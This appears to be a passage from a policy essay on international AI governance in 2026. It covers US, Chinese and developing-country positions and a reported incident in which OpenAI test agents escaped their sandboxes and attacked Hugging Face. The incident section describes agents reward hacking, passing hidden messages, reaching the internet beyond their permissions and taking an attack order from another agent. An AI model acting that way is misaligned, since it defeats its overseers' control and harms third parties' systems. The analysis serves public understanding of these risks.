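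Donald Trump went furthest, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming, and suggested that whoever masters the technology first will win. But he also said that "we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*) and promised to have the Justice Department watch AI closely (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*).

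Earlier that month, Trump had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said the only safeguard needed was a "high IQ" president. In the same post, he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). He was arguing more for presidential discretion than for leaving companies alone. Kratsios was milder at the Security Council the day after Trump's speech, saying that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, as the Chinese state news agency reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

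Few of the proposals before the UN that week would have given anyone the central control that these speakers attacked. António Guterres, speaking a few hours before Trump, asked the leading AI countries to share information on emerging risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. The Call for Control asks states to explore creating an institution. A duty to report accidents would leave every decision about American models in Washington, so opposing central control is a poor reason to reject it.

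### Would an international body do worse?

A national government can act faster than any UN body. Howard Lutnick signed the order to Anthropic three days after Fable 5 came out. But this was partly because the order skipped review by other agencies, which might have asked what it would achieve.

American voters can replace a president and American judges can overturn an order, but nobody can vote out a UN official. This accountability is a real advantage, but it depends on people knowing what their government is doing. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI, and the administration kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. They supported the administration's aims but thought the public should see the terms on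 which the government gets priority access to frontier systems. Publication would still do little for people abroad, who could be harmed if an American model escaped but have no vote on how the United States supervises it.

Aviation shows how foreign regulators can help when a national one is too close to its industry. The American aviation authority had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China's regulator grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the American regulator followed two days later. Several countries had regulators competent enough to reach their own judgement without orders from a world aviation authority. This is an argument for the European testing centre that the Commission is planning.

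The fear that an international body would help rivals has some historical basis. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, so American officials know that a foreign inspector might spy on an American laboratory. But the risk depends on what the body is allowed to see, and is far greater if inspectors can copy a model's parameters than if officials only receive reports after accidents.

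National control also lets rivals refuse to answer American questions. According to 尚 and 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should choose its own controls. If the United States insists on the same principle, it will have no right to know what happened when a Chinese or Russian model escapes, and will have to rely on spies or a rival's goodwill to find out.

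### The White House Accord

A week after the General Assembly speech, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the signatories were planning for AI beyond human ability. The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

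- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

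The passage on break-ins responds to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that summer. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, an internal team would not have been enough, because executives had the warnings and overruled them. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI's history makes that hard to rely on. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors rebelled and he was back within five days.

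The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies, listing SpaceX, xAI's owner, in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines, although the government considers the threat a hoax.

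The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, and Vance said at the signing that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A company that missed a deadline would break no new law. It might still hesitate to miss one, because Trump had boasted of his power over AI companies and his government had already shut off one company's best models by letter. Fear of the president could make the accord work better than its text suggests, but enforcement would then depend on which companies he favoured.

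The signatories disagree with the White House about whether the accord they signed is enough. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reported that six days earlier, Altman and Amodei had told the Security Council that voluntary restraint was not enough. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, treated it as a solution and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The text allows either reading, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that laws might eventually follow.

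Much of the accord would fit into a system of joint oversight. Under the Call for Control, independent experts would also evaluate models, and an outside auditor could do that work. But the accord's auditor works for the company and reports to its board, so another government, such as Norway's, would not learn whether a new model is safe unless somebody passed on the results.

Financial auditing suggests how such a gap might close. For years Beijing refused to let American inspectors examine the work of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to expel those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 Beijing let the inspectors in. The auditors remained private and Chinese, but a foreign authority could check their work. A similar arrangement for AI would need a common standard, access for each side to the other's auditors, and something valuable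 to lose. The accord provides none of these yet and applies to no Chinese laboratory, so for now it is a substitute for joint oversight, though it could later become part of it without Washington having to accept a world regulator.

### Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

Vance's suspicion of large companies is easy to understand in the case of open-weight models. A customer who can download a good Chinese model has less reason to pay OpenAI or Anthropic for theirs. Both companies have urged Washington to treat the free Chinese models as a national security problem, according to EUalive's *Will superintelligence kill us?* (2026). The measures under discussion include sanctions, trade blacklists, and bans on hosting the models on American cloud services or using them on government devices. Each would remove a cheaper competitor from part of the American market.

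EUalive identifies other benefits of warning about danger. A warning makes a rival's next release politically harder and makes paid access to a closed model look like a public service. The warning can be sincere, since an executive who fears AI may still be quicker to notice the dangers in a competitor's business than in their own.

But a company can profit from a warning that is true. DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer, resisted limits on them for years, then supported an international agreement in 1986, partly because it expected to profit from substitutes. The damage was real, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 has largely ended production of the gases. Selling a product while warning about it doesn't prove that a company is insincere either. As EUalive puts it, people can think a product is dangerous and still release it because they expect a competitor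 to do so first.

This motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who gain less from raising the alarm. The experts EUalive cites are worried, but much less so than some people inside the laboratories. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. In mid-2026 a panel of 194 experts estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their typical estimate was 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. If progress is very fast, those figures rise to 1 and 5 per cent. The computer scientist Yann LeCun considers extinction this decade close to impossible.

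Hubinger's figure is therefore at least five times the panel's, for a worse event over a shorter period. That supports the charge of exaggeration, or at least shows that working at a frontier laboratory goes with unusual pessimism. It does not support the word "hoax", because a 2 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity means about 16 million expected deaths. The estimates are guesses and the exact number deserves little weight, but governments spend heavily to prevent far smaller losses.

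In a separate survey, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if present practices continue, and that five would still exceed 10 per cent even with practical precautions. This is less alarming than it sounds, because either a million deaths or $100 billion of damage counted as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The result justifies better cyberdefence but provides little evidence about whether humanity could lose control of AI.

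The people who play down the danger have interests too. Huang called the fears overblown in September, but his company, Nvidia, sells chips to almost everyone who trains a large model and would lose sales in a slowdown. Companies have also used alarm to avoid regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri counts that submission among the arguments against rules. If self-interest discredits OpenAI's 2026 warning about AI, it equally discredits the 2025 warning about China, which American officials found persuasive.

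It is more useful to ask whom each proposal would burden. A ban on hosting Chinese models would hurt Anthropic's competitors without burdening Anthropic, so officials should demand strong evidence before they accept it. Such a ban might also have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to defend itself in July. Amodei's September request that independent evaluators get complete access to frontier laboratories would burden Anthropic as much as anyone. His appeal for slower development would delay Anthropic's products but also make it harder for smaller companies to catch up, depending on where the limits were set.

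### Does removing rules make a country safer?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, responds to the American position in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are in a race and asks whether dropping safety rules helps them win it. He argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China.

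In Abiri's analysis, the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. Speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow developers down substantially.
3. A lead gained without safeguards makes the country safer on balance.

Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead in AI, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. In response to concerns about the cost of rules, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and compares them to the environmental standards that Abiri credits with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD.

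Abiri discusses the third assumption at greatest length, using three periods from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the Senate. In the near term, deregulation removes liability for harm and checks on where content comes from, which helps hackers and propagandists. In the medium term, it removes safeguards that make biological weapons harder to build, such as screening DNA orders and testing models. In the long term, competitors rush to deploy AI that matches or exceeds general human abilities before anyone can control it. Each country that deregulates to gain an advantage therefore adds to a danger that all of them share.

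The evidence on how rules affect competitiveness is thin. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and Abiri's own sources include a review that found generally small effects. A limit on a factory's emissions is very different from a rule that delays a new model by two months in a field where the lead is three months. BYD also owed a great deal to Chinese subsidies. The June order to Anthropic is better evidence for part of Abiri's case, because there were so few clear rules that the company could not have looked up in advance what would trigger it.

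The figures on the lead are stronger, and the three-month gap at the end of 2026 is consistent with them. But a short lead could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself quickly, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. Stricter chip controls might also lengthen the lead, and a government can tighten them while leaving its own companies unregulated.

A larger problem is that fast diffusion weakens Abiri's remedy as well as the policy Abiri criticizes. If AI abilities spread to China within months, they also spread to people who want to build a weapon, whatever American law requires of American models. Some national rules would still help. A company that screens its DNA orders can refuse a dangerous sequence no matter which model designed it, though the buyer could still find a careless supplier abroad. Testing American models before release does much less to prevent harm from models developed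 elsewhere.

Abiri also overstates the long-term step of the argument by writing that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of uncontrollable AI, which nobody knows to be true. It would be enough to claim that deregulation makes this more likely, and that is much easier to defend.

If Abiri is right that rules impose little burden and make a country safer, the United States should adopt them whatever China does, and there is no trap of the kind the title suggests, in which each country deregulates because the others do. If the rules are burdensome, a country that adopts them alone may fall behind, so it needs an agreement with its rivals first. Abiri's main argument supports the first possibility, so it counts more against letting companies police themselves than against national control. Trump could accept the whole argument, ask Congress to turn the accord into law, and still refuse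 UN inspections of American data centres.

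## China's position and the objection that a "free world" framing excludes most states

Neither the White House accord nor Amodei's coalition of democracies covers any Chinese laboratory, and most governments have no part in either. Chinese diplomats object to such arrangements, as do many from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They argue that if AI endangers everyone, treating it as a threat to the free world makes little sense, because that leaves out one of the two countries that build the strongest models and most of the people who would suffer if something went wrong. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty, classes fewer than half of the world's countries as free, and only about a fifth of people live in them.

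### Safety rules as containment

On 24 November 2026 China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security, erecting technological barriers, and inciting bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was criticising American export controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. A year earlier Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, had told the Council to reject "high fences around a small yard", a criticism of the Biden administration, whose officials used the same image to describe strict controls on a short list of technologies.

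Chinese officials suspect that safety rules serve the same purpose as the chip controls. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a careful version of this argument in *Munich in the Age of AI*, recalling that the United States and Europe were setting up institutes to test models while they coordinated restrictions on chips. In Xiao's account, security governance was both a way to manage risk and "a platform for alliance consolidation". Officials in Beijing therefore see the request to test Chinese models as coming from the same governments that refuse to sell China the chips to train them. Amodei gave these officials more evidence in September by proposing, in one essay, both to slow AI down and to widen America's lead.

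The history is less one-sided than Xiao's account suggests. Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed the declaration there. But China was not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes that governments founded a year later.

The best evidence for the objection is a rule on exports of advanced AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It let eighteen close allies buy the chips freely, blocked almost all sales to China and Russia, and capped sales to most other countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and Poland, a NATO member. The United States thus had an official list of countries it trusted with AI, and about nine-tenths of the world's countries were not on it. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies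 had to comply.

Belarus, a close ally of Russia, made the accusation bluntly in the Council's 2025 debate. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, its foreign minister said that the "collective West" was shutting other countries out of AI to gain a military advantage, and was drawing a silicon curtain across the world. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea had used the same image earlier in the debate to describe the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. South Korea is an American ally and was on the list of eighteen, so the worry about exclusion extends beyond China's friends.

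### What China has proposed

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and asked suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It also called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them always under human control. China supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, almost three years before the Call for Control asked UN members to explore one.

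In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Li warned delegates, many from developing nations, of an AI "monopoly". China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference and formally proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Fudan University. Most of the plan's thirteen points concern development, such as digital infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and training for poorer countries. One covers safety, and in it China proposed risk assessments, sharing threat information and preparing joint emergency responses. The Call's signatories asked governments for similar measures fourteen months later.

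China has said much the same at the Security Council. In 2023 its delegate worried that AI could become a "runaway horse". In 2025 Ma asked that AI remain under human control, opposed lethal weapons that operate without human intervention, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), omits his remarks about fences and the yard but includes his request that the UN be the "main channel" for governing AI. Fu repeated that request in November 2026.

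China's own World AI Cooperation Organization, however, is outside the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included ten African and twelve Asian states, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam came to sign two weeks later, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

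China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to do so. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, with a focus on building capacity in developing countries. In late 2026 it had a host city but only one ratification, and no record of work by which to judge it.

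Chinese officials call the organisation a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). China could have put its money and training programmes into a UN agency, but a body in Shanghai gives it more say over the agenda, much as Pax Silica does for the United States. The organisation's members include Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies, so the membership is not limited to autocracies. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows Esther Dweck, a Brazilian cabinet minister, at the July ceremony. China has not persuaded any major Western country to join. It did better with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain, Germany and France joined in 2015 over American objections.

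### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to the risks of AI. They reached no agreement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president. That November, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They are probably right, but Chinese officials who read this would have good reason to say as little as possible.

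The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devoted one sentence to AI. Four days later, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported more details. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

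This was a notable offer from an administration that opposes global control of AI, but it is narrow. An American official could decide that a break-in like July's, at a private company, had nothing to do with national security and not inform Beijing. The offer also works only if China answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

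Donald Trump played the talks down on 24 September, hours before meeting Xi. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." This does not match China's stated position, as China has asked for a UN-led system since 2023. At the White House later that day, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Neither leader offered to limit anything, so Trump may have described what both governments would do more accurately than what China says. On 29 September, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to keep up exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By then, the September contacts had produced an American proposal but no announced agreement.

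Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations could make a safety agreement depend on chip controls. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests that week. If China offered to report accidents in exchange for chips, anyone who believes that the controls protect the American lead would oppose the safety agreement too.

### What African, Asian and Latin American governments want

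Many governments outside the two powers fear that others will use AI against them, or sell it to them on bad terms, more than they fear losing it to China. In the 2025 debate Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned the Council of dependency and "digital colonialism". According to the United Nations' record, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, called the subject "quite visceral" for Africans because ships had carried them into slavery and guns had killed them in the centuries that followed. Kabba saw this history as a reason for global rules, which could limit the power of a few countries and companies over everyone else.

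Some of these governments want stricter rules than the Europeans do. In 2025 Guatemala's foreign minister suggested that the Council consider red lines against AI that improves itself, copies itself without permission or helps to make weapons of mass destruction. The Call later left these red lines out. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

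Pakistan expressed the fear of exclusion most sharply. Jahangir and Hendrix report that it supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of China's organisation, and Dar backed the organisation again that week, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

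How far this fear is justified depends on the rule. A limit on the largest training runs would hardly affect Pakistan, where no company is close to attempting one, and might even narrow its gap with the leading AI countries. Export caps on chips would directly hurt its universities and start-ups, as would a ban on releasing the weights of capable models, which developers in poorer countries can run cheaply and adapt to their own languages. A safety agreement would look less like gatekeeping if poorer states were promised access to models and testers and actually received it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers a precedent, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but many of them later complained that the nuclear powers had not kept their side of the bargain.

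The idea of two camps poorly describes four of the states that signed the Call. Kazakhstan's minister for AI had signed the agreement for China's organisation two months earlier. Singapore was one of the first members of Pax Silica, yet its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has argued for inclusive talks at the UN and would not rule out a role for the Security Council in coordinating the response to an AI incident. Both governments seem to want a place in every forum that might write the rules, which is sensible because neither can write them alone.

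Kenya joined the network of AI safety institutes at its founding in 2024 as the only African member. Workers in Nairobi had already contributed to AI safety by reading and labelling violent and abusive text, which OpenAI used to train its filters. They earned less than two dollars an hour. South Africa put AI on the agenda when it chaired the G20 in 2025. Although the country is a democracy, the United States boycotted its summit that November, and Trump said that South Africa would not be invited to the next one.

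### Replies to the objection

The objection to the "free world" framing does not explain China's choices. The Call does not use that framing and includes much of what China has proposed since 2023, yet China was not among its first signatories. France's invitation to the September Council meeting was also open. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reported that both companies were expected to brief the Council, two weeks after American agencies accused them of copying American models. According to The News International, the executives who spoke at the meeting came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

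For some countries, the enemy really is a government. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told the Council in 2025 that Russia might pass its battlefield experience with AI to North Korea or Iran, and that "free nations" had to be faster. Russia and Iran have since joined China's organisation, and nobody can reasonably ask Ukraine to discuss its air defences there. This is a reason to keep military cooperation among allies, but it doesn't justify telling only allies when an AI model has escaped.

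Another reply is that when Chinese diplomats say AI must remain under human control, they include control by a ruling party that voters cannot remove. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must register these services and assess their security before release. A user in China who asks a chatbot about the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 will not get a direct answer. Democracies have a good reason to keep that party from writing standards on what models may say.

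The same rules also make China a more plausible partner on safety, because its regulators can already stop a release, a power American regulators mostly lack. Zhang reports that on 14 September 2026 the Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated list of risks and recommended countermeasures. Earlier versions were guidance without legal force. But the Chinese government can make a company remove a political answer, so it could also make the company test whether its models help users develop biological weapons, if it chose to.

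China's military record is less consistent with its speeches. Some of the distillation research that the Jamestown Foundation reviewed had military links. In 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed principles for the responsible military use of AI at a summit in Seoul, but China did not. The United States joined China in refusing a similar text in Spain in February 2026. China says it wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but in UN talks it has defined the unacceptable ones so narrowly that the ban would exempt any weapon its operator can still switch off, including nearly every weapon an army would want to buy.

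The most important doubt is whether China would let inspectors in. China repeatedly stresses sovereignty in its proposals, and Pandaily reports that each member of the new organisation could develop AI in line with its own circumstances. Those principles are difficult to reconcile with foreign experts examining AI models in China. In July 2021 China rejected a plan by the World Health Organization, a UN agency it belongs to, for a second study of the origins of Covid-19 that would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

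China has accepted inspection in other cases. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections under it. In 2022 it gave way and let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In the first case every member accepted the same inspections, and in the second China had a great deal of money to lose. Neither condition holds for AI today. As long as the United States rejects any international control, China can support a UN institution without risking an inspection of DeepSeek's computers. If the United States offered to open one of its own laboratories to inspection on equal terms, Beijing would have to accept or refuse, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in making such an offer.

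## What the incidents of 2026 show about where the danger comes from

Whether inspecting a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco would help depends on where the danger comes from. If models can act against their developers' wishes, inspectors need to see how a company trains and tests them. But a careful developer could pass every inspection, and if the main danger is people who misuse models, the attacks would continue with another developer's model. The fear of a foreign supplier still rests mostly on one event, the eighteen days in June when Washington withdrew Anthropic's best models, but 2026 produced much more evidence about the dangers from models themselves and from the people who use them.

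### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the models as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents that got stuck on these went looking for answers elsewhere.

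In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. They then used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. By 4 July the agents' traffic had crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed before the people leading the response understood how the agents had been using it. Within days the agents had a new message board. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them with previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's live systems.

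METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The damage was modest by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The attack was also pointless, because most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They had read online that the test would also check how they got the answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

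The two companies agree on the main facts, and OpenAI's account is credible because it is unflattering to the company. The cause is less certain. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, the model being trained tried more often to cheat by probing the computers around a task, and that training then rewarded these attempts. It thinks this "may have contributed". It also believes the secret messages grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI worked them out afterwards and had not predicted either effect.

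The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the case, two days before the Security Council met in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

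The panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", a point China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same day in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). The panel reasoned that a local failure could spread across national borders. The incident is a weak example of that, since both companies are based in the United States, no state was in danger, and Hugging Face had simply reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026).

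### Was it the system or the company?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's account. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. On this view, the system did what its makers built it to do, and the remedy is to hold the company liable. They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as a mind's thoughts, because it is only text that is plausible given the training data and context.

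They are right that a company should not be able to blame its product. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives its customers, and later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. It also had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. The improved version it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. So the company could probably have made the break-in much less likely with tools it already had.

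Liability doesn't remove the hazard. Many countries make a tiger's keeper pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, because tigers are dangerous. Incentives also explain only part of what happened. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part. One stopped because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face's real systems, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A developer who cannot predict which agents will refuse has a control problem, whether or not the agents have anything like a mind. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that Anthropic's models also got out of their tests. Carelessness at OpenAI therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

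Security researchers described the intrusion as noisy, old-school and stoppable, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*. The new element was the operator's speed and autonomy, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, said the case felt different from AI that helps people attack, because the model treated the internet as "just another obstacle" on the way to its goal. He added that the model had not gone rogue in the science-fiction sense.

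For nine days nobody knew this was an accident. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but could not say which model it was or who was running it. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July. A victim cannot easily tell a runaway system from a hostile user, and mistaking one for the other would matter far more if the target were a Chinese electricity grid and the attack were traced to an American company.

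The incident gives less support to the view that Europe's main danger is dependence. Hugging Face had never bought the model that harmed it, so a European supplier would not have protected it. European law might not have helped either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the EU's rules may not cover the main model involved, which OpenAI kept for internal research. Dependence did matter during the clean-up, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, then admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, which gave Hugging Face better tools.

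### People who attack with AI

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using software written to test an organisation's own defences. They ran it with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program against the European Commission.

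The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker could not. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026). The NCSC had predicted much of this in an earlier forecast for the period to 2027. It expected more intrusions by existing methods and thought that capable open models would make it easier for others to build similar tools.

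Attacks that use no new techniques can still be dangerous, because AI can try known ones against a very large number of targets. But because the techniques are known, a hospital can secure its systems against them without waiting for a treaty, a chip ban or a European AI model.

The size of the rise is hard to judge. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that British officials said on 3 November that software makers were finding far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the marked rise in attacks had begun in September. Both statements can be true because attacks could have risen by much less than the number of known flaws. But they suggest that the trend was recent and the agency was only beginning to measure it.

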